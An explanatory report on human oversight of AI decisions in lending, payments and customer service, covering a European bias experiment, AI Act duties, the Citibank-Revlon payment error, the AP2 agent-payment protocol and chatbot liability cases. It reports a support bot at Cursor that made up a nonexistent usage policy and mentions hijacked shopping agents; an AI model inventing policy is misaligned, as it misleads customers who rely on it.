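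The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each applicant did as many simple sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also decided how much to pay back to a lender whose 100 points the applicant would invest and turn into 300. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not receive gender or nationality.

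In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals from the two countries chose whom to lend to or hire, picking one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone (460 people), with the fair AI (474) or with the generic AI (477). The AI graded every applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told people in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

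They hardly followed the AI. Even when its advice was strongest, they picked the applicant it preferred only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues attribute this to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of the automation bias that physicians showed with faulty drafts.

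The aversion cost them money:

| Average result | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to bankers, own choices | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Points repaid if they had followed the AI | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Sums done by people hired, own choices | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Sums done if they had followed the AI | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. The AI's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had too little data to set some aside for testing the models.

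Although the professionals mostly ignored the advice, it changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans overall, though the bankers among them did not discriminate by gender or nationality. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead of women and chose Italians less often. The preference for men was clearest among male professionals. With the fair AI, the professionals no longer favoured women, but it did not reduce German professionals' preference for Germans. The fair AI's grades left out nationality, but the professionals could see each applicant's nationality and took it into account themselves.

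Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI could help a prejudiced lender discriminate more precisely. A lender who prefers men but can only guess who will repay sometimes picks a woman by mistake. If an accurate AI removes the guesswork, he can favour men in every close case. The experiment showed no sign of this. Professionals favoured the types of applicant they had said they preferred, but about as much with AI as without it.

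Participants who had used the generic AI rated it as fair as others rated the fair AI, despite the warning. Participants' reports of how much they had relied on the AI were also unrelated to how often they had followed it. A bank therefore can't find out whether its reviewers defer to a score by asking them.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results support that conclusion for this kind of oversight. Removing gender from the model reduced gender bias, but when the model included gender, having a professional make the final choice did not cancel the model's bias.

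The experiment's results are weaker evidence against review as Birch does it. The professionals had authority and used it, but they knew only six facts about each applicant, saw no documents and could not ask anyone a question. Nobody told them whether their earlier choices had turned out well. The bankers earned an average of €4.40, and they had to turn down one person in each pair, which a real lender doesn't have to do. An underwriter with three months of bank statements might correct a biased score much better, but this experiment didn't test that.

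In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally prioritized their employer's perspective over challenging its norms, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking for bias in both the AI's advice and the final decisions made after people intervene. For Cedar, that would mean comparing its overrides across nationalities. If its employees lend to 45% of low-scoring Germans but 30% of low-scoring Italians with similar files, the bank has a problem that testing the score alone would not reveal.

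### The AI Act's duties and their new date

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret or disregard its output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, here the bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

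Neither article requires a person to approve each loan or refusal. The Act does require two people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. For credit, it requires that someone *can* intervene. It partly addresses that person's authority and competence, but a bank could formally comply with reviewers who see only the score and its explanation.

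Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of writing this psychological concept into the law in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness seems to be a weak remedy. Training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan, and a plain warning didn't stop the generic AI from influencing the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Those professionals also made the opposite mistake, which Article 14 does not mention, of rejecting advice that would have served them better.

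None of these duties binds lenders yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The package entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the systems whose rules now start on 2 December 2027, and Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and those sections include both articles.

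The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and slow preparations in member states as reasons for the changes. It also relaxes a training duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy" and now only have to take measures to support its development. The change to the rules on sensitive data is more useful for applicants. The Act already allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to process data such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to organisations that use the systems, so a bank could check whether its own reviewers are treating ethnic groups differently.

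Article 22 of the GDPR has not yet changed. In a separate package, the European Commission has proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be permissible even where a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier to use, since Aster's automated refusals could count as necessary even if an employee could handle them. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

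The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November, an article by Turki listed on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now, lenders must follow Article 22 as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

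### British and American rules

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person, such as credit scoring. Aster's signatures would very likely fail this test. But the Act doesn't specify what a reviewer must know or do, so British courts and regulators face much the same questions about authority, competence and information.

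Failing the test matters less in Britain than in the EU. EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. The British Act generally permits them, with tighter limits when they rely on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The lender must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. If Aster operated in Britain, it could therefore stop collecting signatures, admit that its software decides, and spend the money saved on a few competent people to handle challenges. Most applicants would be no worse off, because the signatures never protected them.

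American federal law gives loan applicants no general right to a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender can't avoid explaining a refusal by having an employee sign it, and has no reason to exaggerate its employees' role. In the United States, OQ could have learned the main reasons for the refusal and disputed errors in her credit file, but she could not generally have insisted that a person at the bank reconsider her application.

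Colorado tried to add that right in its 2024 AI Act, which covered high-risk AI in lending and other fields. The Act provided for appeals against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, while the terms of these duties were still in dispute, lawmakers postponed them to 30 June 2026.

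## Payments that need a second person or a signed approval

Banks required a second person's approval for large payments long before anyone used AI to prepare them. Under the usual rule, known as *maker-checker* or dual control, one employee enters a payment and another releases it.

Suppose a clerk at a building firm enters a payment of $48,000 to a timber supplier. The clerk's login lets him create payments but not release them, and the bank's software stops anyone, whatever their rank, from releasing a payment they created. The finance manager compares the payment with the invoice and releases it. If she does nothing, the money stays in the account. She can release up to $100,000 herself, and anything larger also needs a director's approval. A log records who entered, changed and released each payment.

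People can get around each of these controls. If the manager lends the clerk her password, the software no longer ensures that a second person approves the payment. If the software doesn't add up payments to the same supplier, the clerk can split $150,000 into two payments of $75,000 and avoid needing the director's approval. Someone who reads the log would see both tricks, but only after the money has gone.

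Maker-checker works best against theft, because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. An AI that prepares payments fits into it easily, since it gets the clerk's permissions and can't release payments. The rule is less reliable against honest mistakes, because the second person has to notice what the first missed.

### How three approvals let $900 million leave Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent about $900 million. No AI was involved. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit in New York, described the events in a February 2021 ruling.

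Citibank administered a loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August it had to pay the lenders some interest. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter a repayment of the entire loan and divert the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. Staff had to divert it because Flexcube sent any payment out of the bank by default, according to *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, an account by the law firm Cadwalader.

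The screen listed the loan's components under short labels, each with a tick box and a space for an account number. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to enter the wash account beside PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, but they entered it only beside PRINCIPAL.

Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. One contractor entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager at the bank gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in PRINCIPAL was enough. The manager replied by email, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

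Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would be sent out of the bank, with a yes-or-no prompt to continue but no amount. The staff expected this warning because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, and the contractor completing the payment clicked "yes". Citibank found the error the next day.

As with pairs of physicians reviewing the same case, extra approvers help only if they don't all make the same mistake. The approvers at Citibank shared a false belief about what the software would do, and adding more people with that belief would not have stopped the payment. More time wouldn't have helped much either, unless someone had used it to look up the instructions for those three fields.

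None of the three approvers was shown the total about to leave the bank, which would have exposed the mistake. They inferred it from the settings on a form that described the payment in code. A line reading "$902 million will leave Citibank" would probably have stopped all three, and so would a rule that compared the outgoing total with the $7.8 million they meant to approve. The same risk arises when an AI drafts both a payment and the summary that the approver reads. The figures on the approver's screen should come from the payment itself, because the AI can repeat its mistake in the summary.

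One mistaken payment does not show that six-eye review was useless. Furman wrote that the unprecedented nature of the mistake suggested the process "has generally been successful", according to Banking Dive, a trade publication. That is fair, but the lack of other famous failures doesn't show how many errors the second and third reviewers caught. He also thought banks could take other, relatively costless steps to reduce errors and make mistaken payments easier to recover. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that needed automating. Software that could pay interest without a pretend repayment of the whole loan would not have needed those three fields.

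### Two years to get the money back

Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. They pointed out that the payments matched what Revlon owed them and argued that a sophisticated bank was unlikely to make such a mistake. Furman ruled in their favour under the *discharge for value* doctrine, which can let a creditor keep money paid by mistake if it settles a real debt and the creditor had no notice of the error.

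The Second Circuit appeals court reversed the result in *Citibank v. Brigade* on 8 September 2022. McGuireWoods' *I Can't Get No Satisfaction* summarises the court's two reasons. First, the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked questions, since the loan was trading far below its face value and Revlon had recently tried to avoid an early repayment date. Second, the debt was not yet due. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that it had another three years to run, according to Lincoln Daily News, so the lenders could not use the doctrine. The court sent the case back to Furman to proceed on that basis.

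Citibank therefore won, but only after two years of litigation, and one of the court's two grounds depended on the loan not being due on the day of the transfer. A bank can't count on recovering a mistaken transfer, which is a good reason to check payments before releasing them.

### A code tied to the amount and the payee

In the European Union, the customer often approves electronic payments. *Strong customer authentication* requires the payer to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

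Checking only the customer's identity would not stop malware that waits for a genuine customer to log in and then changes the payment. For remote payments, the rules therefore also require *dynamic linking*. Under Article 5, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate a code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code.

For example, a woman uses her banking app to pay her plumber €480. The app shows the amount and his name, and confirming with her fingerprint creates a code tied to that amount and his account. If malware replaces his account with a thief's, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank must reject it. This is a bound approval. It would have exposed a mismatch like Citibank's, because a code for $7.8 million would not be valid for a payment of $902 million.

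The code proves that the customer approved this payment, but it can't show that she understood why she was making it or protect her from a mistaken belief about the payee. In *spoofing*, a fraudster poses as her bank and persuades her to send money to a "safe" account. She sees the right amount and account number, confirms both, and loses the money.

The rule is also less effective for large batches. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees, and a company that asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) about this noted that one file might contain thousands of account numbers. Software can easily bind a code to all of them, but no finance manager will read them all, so a thief's account could go unnoticed in a payroll of 2,000 employees if the total is plausible.

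Sometimes the final amount isn't known when the customer approves a payment. The European Banking Federation asked the EBA about card purchases that end up costing more or less than the customer authenticated. This can happen, for example, when a supermarket weighs fruit after the customer has paid online. The problem is larger when an AI agent will buy something next week at a price that hasn't been set.

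### Where European law skips the check

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which contains these rules, lets payment providers skip strong authentication when the risk is low. The main exemptions are:

| Payment | Main condition for skipping authentication |
|---|---|
| Small online payment | Up to €30, with a running limit of €100 or five payments since the last authentication |
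| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50, with a running limit of €150 or five payments |
| Transport fare or parking fee | Paid at an unattended terminal |
| Payment to a trusted payee | The customer has already authenticated a list containing that payee |
| Repeated payment | Same amount and payee each time, with the first payment authenticated |
| Online payment judged low-risk | Up to €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

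The running limits matter as much as the limits on single payments, because they stop a thief with stolen card details from making €30 purchases all day. The bank has to ask for authentication once the thief has spent about €100 to €150.

The exemption for low-risk payments is the most interesting because it depends on the provider's fraud rate. For online card payments, a provider may exempt purchases of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%. It loses the exemption if its fraud rate rises above the limit. Utah's pilots also relax approval based on their results, but they rely heavily on how often physicians agree with the AI. The fraud rate is a much more direct measure of the harm that the check is meant to prevent, although banks only count the fraud they detect.

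A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current law. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but the regulation still needed the European Parliament's second reading, signature and publication. *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor, says the measures will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication. *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, instead counts the months from the regulation's entry into force, 20 days after publication. On either count, the new rules won't apply before mid-2028.

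### Signed mandates for AI shopping agents

Online payment systems are generally designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an AI agent shops for a customer, the seller has to find out whether the customer authorised the purchase, and the bank needs evidence if the customer later denies it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to supply that evidence. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups will continue to develop it.

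In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the evidence of a customer's approval is a set of *mandates*, signed digital records of what the customer has authorised. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant which goods the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The agent drafts both, but the customer must approve them on a *trusted surface*, such as a confirmation screen on a phone, which no language model may operate. Deterministic code must also perform every check of a mandate, even at a company that otherwise uses AI to handle its orders. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, which is sensible because the agent reads web pages written by strangers and can spend money.

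Suppose a woman asks her agent for a pair of gold trainers and stays to approve the purchase. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout record with the goods, the price of $199 and the terms of sale. The trusted surface displays the purchase, and she approves it with her fingerprint. The Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate both contain a *hash* of the shop's record, a short code computed from the record's contents that changes if any of them change. The company that holds her card details checks the Payment Mandate before issuing a payment token. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout. If she does nothing, the agent has no valid mandate and can't pay.

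The hash ties her approval to everything in the shop's record, which is more than European law requires. If that record includes a 30-day right of return, the shop can't remove it unnoticed after she has signed.

The signature may not be the customer's own, however, because AP2 allows a trusted agent provider to sign with its own key in place of hers. The mandate then shows that the company vouches for her approval, which is weaker evidence in a dispute between her and that company. AP2 also lets one company play several or all roles, so the agent's developer could both run the confirmation screen and hold the card details. A bank that applied separation of duties strictly would want someone else to control at least one of those checks.

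AP2 doesn't specify who pays when something goes wrong. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the mandates as evidence to help payment networks establish liability, and leaves the handling of disputes to others. If a customer approves the wrong shoes, even a perfect record of her approval doesn't settle whether she, the shop or the agent's developer should bear the cost.

PayPal explains AP2 to developers, and the payment processor Worldline's guide, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, encourages merchants to prepare for it. Both use the names "Cart Mandate" and "Intent Mandate" from an earlier version of the protocol. Guides and sample code are evidence of preparation, but they don't show how many people let agents spend their money.

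### Buying later under conditions approved in advance

The first version of AP2 concentrated on purchases with the customer present, but the current one also covers purchases made while she is away. For these, she signs *open* mandates that set conditions, and the agent later signs *closed* mandates for a particular purchase. The companies involved check the agent's signature and whether the purchase meets her conditions.

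According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, those conditions can include a price range, a list of permitted payees or cards, a date range, and a total budget for repeated purchases. In the documentation's example, the customer permits the purchase of one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200, with the permission expiring after an hour, and the agent buys them for $199.

When the customer is away, the agent can complete a purchase that meets the conditions without her, so doing nothing no longer stops the payment. The merchant can still refuse to go on until she returns to confirm the purchase. AP2's documentation suggests this when the merchant isn't sure it can meet her needs, for instance because her request doesn't name a specific product.

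The agent also must not use one permission for several checkouts, so it can try again only after a rejection. The wording puts this duty on the agent, but a faulty or hijacked agent could ignore it. The company that issues the payment tokens should therefore keep its own count, as it already must when a customer sets a total budget.

The specification has a small inconsistency that recalls Flexcube. It defines the limits of a price range as whole numbers of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. If the confirmation screen treats the field as cents and the payment software treats it as dollars, a customer could approve a limit of $200 and authorise one of $20,000. Developers will probably catch this in testing, but the customer could not, because her screen would show $200.

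### Approval of a payment or of a rule

With an open mandate, the customer approves a rule, and software applies it to a purchase she hasn't seen. This doesn't meet the definition of an approval gate used above for clinics and insurers, which requires a person to approve each specific action.

A reasonable reply is that people authorise payments this way all the time. Someone who says "buy those trainers if they cost less than $200" has surely agreed to pay $199, and showing her the final price would add nothing. If the rule is limited to one product, one shop and one hour, it leaves so little open that it hardly differs from approving the payment.

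The reply is weaker when the permission is broader. One of the documentation's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily enforce the spending limit. But "close to the main stage" is not one of AP2's standard conditions, which match products by their identifiers. The agent would have to turn the phrase into a list of acceptable seats or use its judgement. If it lists seats at the side with a blocked view, the customer has to notice that before she signs. As a safeguard, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the request, but a misunderstanding can survive that too, as one survived the emails at Citibank.

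The standard conditions also leave out things that might change her mind, such as the right to return the goods. They cover only products, shops and payment details. A price may have fallen below $200 because the shop no longer accepts returns. She could have seen that at the final checkout if she had been present, but without her, a purchase on those terms could still satisfy every condition she signed. Developers can define further conditions, but a customer can only ask for the ones she thinks of.

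In practice, permission in advance is as good as approval unless seeing the final purchase could plausibly change the customer's decision. If it could, she has delegated the decision, and the spending limit caps how much she can lose. A shopper who writes her own rule and risks her own $200 needs much less protection than the patients who bore the loss when Cigna's doctors applied a general policy to their claims.

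Letting an agent buy without approval is often worthwhile. If it gets 2% of a household's $40 grocery orders wrong and the shop refunds half of those, the average loss is 40 cents an order, less than the value of the time most people would spend checking it. If it gets 5% of $1,000 ticket purchases wrong, with no refunds, the average loss is $50, and a minute's check seems worthwhile. But popular tickets may sell out within that minute, so waiting for approval can do harm here too, though losing a concert seat is much less serious than waiting for an ambulance.

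European law makes delegation harder. In Worldline's example, a customer tells an agent to buy limited-edition trainers on release day if they cost less than €250. That permission names the shop but not the exact amount, so on its own it doesn't seem to satisfy Article 5, which ties the code to a specific amount. The purchase is too large for the €30 exemption and doesn't qualify as a repeated payment. The bank could ask the customer to confirm the final price, but that would defeat the purpose of the permission. A card provider with a fraud rate of 0.06% or less could exempt the purchase as low-risk, but it would then be relying on its record of preventing fraud rather than on the customer's approval of the price.

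## Customer service replies, refunds and who answers for them

A shopper who lets an AI agent buy trainers sets the agent's limits and accepts the risk. In customer service, the company chooses the AI, and a customer may learn that its answer was wrong only after relying on it to spend money.

### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt needed a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests once travel was complete.

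Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, the day before flying home. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link, but the airline still didn't pay. Moffatt then brought a small claim in British Columbia, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided it on 14 February 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

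Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's argument was broader than his paraphrase, because it also covered human staff. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from the chatbot or an ordinary page.

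The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. On 9 June 2026, a Munich court rejected a similar defence from Google, whose AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google said users could check the sources themselves, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

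Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been $670.88 by the decision's own figures, because Rivers made two addition errors that each cost Moffatt $10. In one of them, he replaced Moffatt's correct sum with a wrong one.

His reasoning makes the company responsible for the chatbot's reply whether or not an employee had approved it. Approval could still matter as evidence, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company failed to take reasonable care that the statement was accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot against its own policies would have a better defence than Air Canada, which told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a better-prepared company might do better. A small-claims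 decision also does not bind other courts.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, also tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if their AI agent does something illegal. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a business answers for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

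### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", which was a bot. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but no such rule existed.

The story spread quickly among programmers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes the apology from Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company behind Cursor. He wrote that the company had recently changed the security of login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the problem.

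Air Canada's customers could at least have checked the chatbot's answer against a correct page, while Cursor's customers received an email with a made-up rule that explained what they were seeing. A support worker who knew the subscription terms would probably have stopped the email, but one who knew only that the company had just tightened its login security might well have approved it, just as physicians tend to miss errors that sound plausible.

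Cursor responded by labelling its AI-written support emails. The label gives customers a reason to doubt an answer, but they still need someone who knows the correct answer.

### What a company can check instead of every reply

In an invented example, a company's AI handles 10,000 conversations a day and writes six replies in each. If an employee spent 30 seconds checking each reply, the checks would take 500 hours a day, or about 62 people working eight-hour shifts. Those employees could answer many of the customers themselves in that time. Customers would also have to wait for approval of every reply, which is tolerable when messaging a doctor's office but not in a live chat.

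Companies can check less, in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What the AI may do alone | What a person does | If the person does nothing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved text only | Choose and send a stored answer | Approves each text once | The AI can't use the text | Outdated text, or the wrong choice of text |
| Approval for actions | Answer questions | Approves refunds, account closures and contract changes | The action waits | False statements and refusals |
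| Approval above a sum | Decide small refunds | Decides large ones | Large refunds wait | Small wrongful refusals |
| Hand-over on request | Everything, until the customer asks | Takes over the conversation | The customer keeps waiting | Errors the customer doesn't suspect |

Stored answers would probably have prevented the Cursor email, because nobody would knowingly have approved an answer about a policy that did not exist. But approved answers can also be wrong. Air Canada's misleading sentence could easily have been a stored answer, and every customer who asked would then have received the same mistake. A single correction would also have fixed it for everyone. However, a bot limited to stored answers can't help with unusual problems.

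OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends a looser approach, in which developers convert help-centre articles into instructions and the agent writes its own replies from them. The guide includes a prompt for having another AI model do the conversion. That step can introduce an error before the agent answers any customers, so it would be sensible for a person to compare the new instructions with the original article, which takes an hour or two rather than 500 hours a day.

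### Approving actions but not words

OpenAI suggests rating each of the agent's tools as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. OpenAI says that cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It says the agent should also hand over to a person if it repeatedly fails to understand what the customer wants.

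This is a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but the guide doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or how to measure it. By contrast, Utah's prescription pilots use a count of cases and European payment rules use a provider's fraud rate, both of which can be measured.

The guide's examples also omit human approval. Its sample code gives an order-management agent a tool for starting refunds, with no approval step. In a diagram of safety checks, AI classifiers and fixed rules check a message demanding a $1,000 refund, and if it passes, the software calls the refund function. The examples are meant to be simple, but a developer who copied them would build a refund agent without the oversight that the guide recommends a few pages later.

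At L'Oréal, staff decide first and the AI carries out the steps. An adviser who wanted to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Now the adviser types a prompt. Because the adviser decides to give the discount before the AI does anything, there is no AI recommendation to accept too readily, though somebody should still check that the AI issued the right code. The 64% saving is in the time taken to handle a case and doesn't measure errors.

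The payment company Klarna is a better-known example of a company changing its mix of AI and staff, but the evidence here is thin. Amiram Shachar, who runs a security company, told Goldman that after complaints about its chatbot's false answers, Klarna had reversed its plan to replace all its human agents. Shachar doesn't work for Klarna and gave no figures.

Requiring approval only for a chatbot's actions works when they are easy to separate from its words, which isn't always the case. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because the price was too good. The dealer in effect treated the price as a proposal that still needed approval, while the customer had reason to read it as an offer. The law generally allows people to withdraw an offer before the other side accepts it, so the dealer may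 have been within its rights. But if the customer accepts first, the chatbot's words may have created a contract. A company that wants a person to approve prices should keep the chatbot from naming one, or have it say clearly that the price is provisional.

Refusals are a bigger gap, because an AI that tells a customer she isn't entitled to a refund doesn't use the refund tool, so there is no action for anyone to approve. OpenAI's guide is for companies that build agents, and it mostly covers risks to those companies. The health insurance laws, which legislators wrote to protect patients, instead require a clinician to approve refusals.

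### Whom a $200 threshold protects

A developer's post on a Shopify forum, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, has the same emphasis. The developer is building an AI that can issue refunds of up to about $200, and wants merchants to feel comfortable removing manual approval. The developer proposes a hard cap on each refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a record of every action. These safeguards would limit a merchant's losses and help the merchant reconstruct what happened. None of them is meant to help customers whose refunds the AI wrongly refuses.

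In a hypothetical example, an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests worth $1 million. Of these, 800 (8%) exceed $200 each, and together they account for $600,000. If employees decide only those 800, at three minutes each, they spend 40 hours instead of 500 and still review 60% of the money.

Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 5% of requests and wrongly grants another 5%, whatever their size, and the employees correct 60% of each kind of error without adding new ones. Suppose also that the requests the AI gets wrong are of average value for their group.

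| | Above $200 | $200 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 | 9,200 |
| Wrong refusals before review | 40, worth $30,000 | 460, worth $20,000 |
| Wrong payments before review | 40, worth $30,000 | 460, worth $20,000 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong payments corrected | 24 | 0 |

On small requests, the shop pays $20,000 in refunds that it doesn't owe and withholds $20,000 in refunds that it does owe. Apart from any lost goodwill, these errors cancel out for the shop, but not for its customers, because the people who get undeserved refunds are not the people who are wrongly refused them.

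The threshold prevents $18,000 of the shop's $50,000 in wrong payments and $18,000 of the customers' $50,000 in wrong refusals. But the shop bears its losses as a single sum, while each customer bears their own, and 476 of the 500 customers whom the AI would wrongly refuse still get nothing. If employees see only large payments, not refusals, as OpenAI's phrase "authorizing large refunds" suggests, all 500 get nothing.

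The shop could have employees review small refusals too. Suppose the AI refuses 1,000 small requests, including the 460 it refuses wrongly. At $30 an hour, reviewing them would cost $1,500, and employees would return about $12,000 to 276 customers. This is well worth doing for the customers, but the shop would pay for both the reviews and the refunds, $13,500 in all, so it has little financial reason to do it unless wrongly refused customers stop shopping there.

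Letting the AI grant small refunds but never refuse them would be simpler and would help all 460 customers. But it would also pay about $23,500 to the 540 people the AI had rightly refused, and probably more once other customers heard about it. Reviewing the refusals is cheaper in this example.

According to the consumer group Which?, the CMA's guidance suggests that businesses have a person actively check that an AI agent is deciding correctly. A shop could do this by reviewing a random sample of refusals of small refunds every week. Customers in the sample who were wrongly refused would get their money, and if there were many of them, the shop could correct the AI and reopen the other refusals.

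### The right to reach a person

Some laws give customers a right to speak to a human but leave it to them to start the review. Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), prohibits companies from offering only automated service. A customer who calls or writes electronically can ask for a person at any point, and that person must answer in real time. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the customer can ask for a supervisor, who must take over within three minutes or call back the same working day.

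The law covers suppliers of basic services such as water, energy, post and passenger transport, whatever their size. It also covers other consumer businesses that have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million on their balance sheet. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first.

The law requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average", which confuses a percentage with an average. If 90 of 100 customers wait one minute and five wait half an hour, those 95 wait about two and a half minutes on average, which would meet the requirement. The law appears to set no limit for the other five. A rule that 95% of customers must each wait less than three minutes would be clearer and stricter.

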